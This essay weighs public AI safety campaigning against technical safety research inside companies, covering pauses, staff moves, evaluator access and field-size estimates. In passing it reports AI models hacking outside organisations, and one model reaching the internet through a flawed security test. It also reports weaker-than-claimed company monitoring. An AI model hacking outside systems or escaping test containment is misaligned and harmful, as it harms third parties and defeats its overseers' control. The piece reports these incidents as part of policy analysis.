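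Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them for good reasons. But on either account, the researchers lost their jobs in a dispute about information, and it did not take a public campaign for that to happen. Research inside a company depends on what the employer lets staff see and whom it lets them tell. Staying quiet in public may reduce the risk of conflict with the employer without eliminating it.

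Mowshowitz writes that the companies are not giving outside evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the public can leave the subject to experts, since voters and legislators have to decide how much to trust the companies using the more flattering evidence.

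Researchers who stay can still put pressure on their employers, because they can leave. Several senior people responsible for safety and ethics had left OpenAI by August, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the August pause. If so, the pause was partly a concession to staff. By the time of the November Axios report, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought training should stop. Employees who want training to stop are hard to place in either camp, because they do quiet technical work but agree with the campaigners about delay. They have evidently begun telling reporters about their views.

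### Whether campaigning takes from research

The simplest objection to campaigning is that it takes people and money away from research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on the rest of the field, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. Its estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Technical research therefore fell from 75% of the field to about 55%, but the number of people doing it doubled. That number might have grown faster if fewer people had gone into policy, though some of those people could not have done machine-learning research, and some may have joined the field only because of the public warnings.

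Campaigns are also cheap compared with what companies can spend. MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach in 2026. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring before its November announcement, and it then began moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. If each of those 100 costs the company $500,000 a year, which is probably an underestimate, the transfer is worth $50 million a year, about 15 times MIRI's outreach budget. A campaign that made such a transfer even slightly more likely would have added at least as many research hours, on average, as it used.

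It is hard to establish whether any campaign influenced Amodei's call for a slowdown, and he does not credit campaigners. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he complained that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable. He still called for a slowdown eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that advances in AI since roughly the summer helped to change his mind.

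Siddiqui reports that Altman's interest in a joint pause followed resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and reports of what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan, so it may have given up less than usual by slowing down. Public warnings were one of several pressures, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Most of those warnings came after the August pause had begun, so they cannot explain it.

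Researchers who campaign could lose access and trust, even if campaigning costs them little money. The evidence for this is weak so far. The most prominent dispute about access in 2026 concerned contact with an evaluator, and the limits on evaluators inside companies have more to do with trade secrets than with politics. METR published harsh criticism of Anthropic's February report, but Anthropic still showed it confidential material for the review in October. OpenAI agreed to let METR assess its largest reinforcement learning run. However, METR criticises particular claims in technical language and does not call for a ban on the companies' main business. A company might treat an evaluator that called for one very differently. Researchers who expect such treatment will also keep their opinions to themselves, so the damage would be hard to see from outside.

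Nolan reports that Anthropic faces mounting criticism from AI safety advocates it once counted as its closest allies. This criticism may make cooperation more difficult. But if Anthropic fears losing the good opinion of safety researchers, it may try harder to keep it, as Amodei's story about recruits suggests.

In other ways, the two strategies clearly help each other. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which no campaigner could have discovered. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among the incidents that widened support for caution. But quiet testing also caused some of the incidents. Meta's model reached the internet and hacked another company because of a mistake in setting up a security test. And Google did not disclose that its model had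 hacked three companies until The Wall Street Journal asked, so findings do not always become public without pressure.

Delay can give safety research more staff as well as more time. Many of the employees Anthropic moved to safety projects had worked on reinforcement learning, pre-training and the systems that run its models, so postponing the next model freed some of the people best able to make it safer. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen their safeguards. His priorities are better operations, alignment, interpretability and testing.

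A badly designed delay can interrupt safety research. OpenAI's September pause stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, so for 11 days researchers could not run many of the experiments that would show whether those models were safe. In August, OpenAI had moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, which is a sensible order for any future pause, voluntary or compulsory. Campaigners who draft a moratorium need safety researchers to tell them which experiments to exempt.

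Anthropic plans to resume training in January. METR's next review could then provide the fairest assessment of the six-week pause, if it finds that the risk is low because of the safeguards and no longer mainly because the models are too weak to do much harm.
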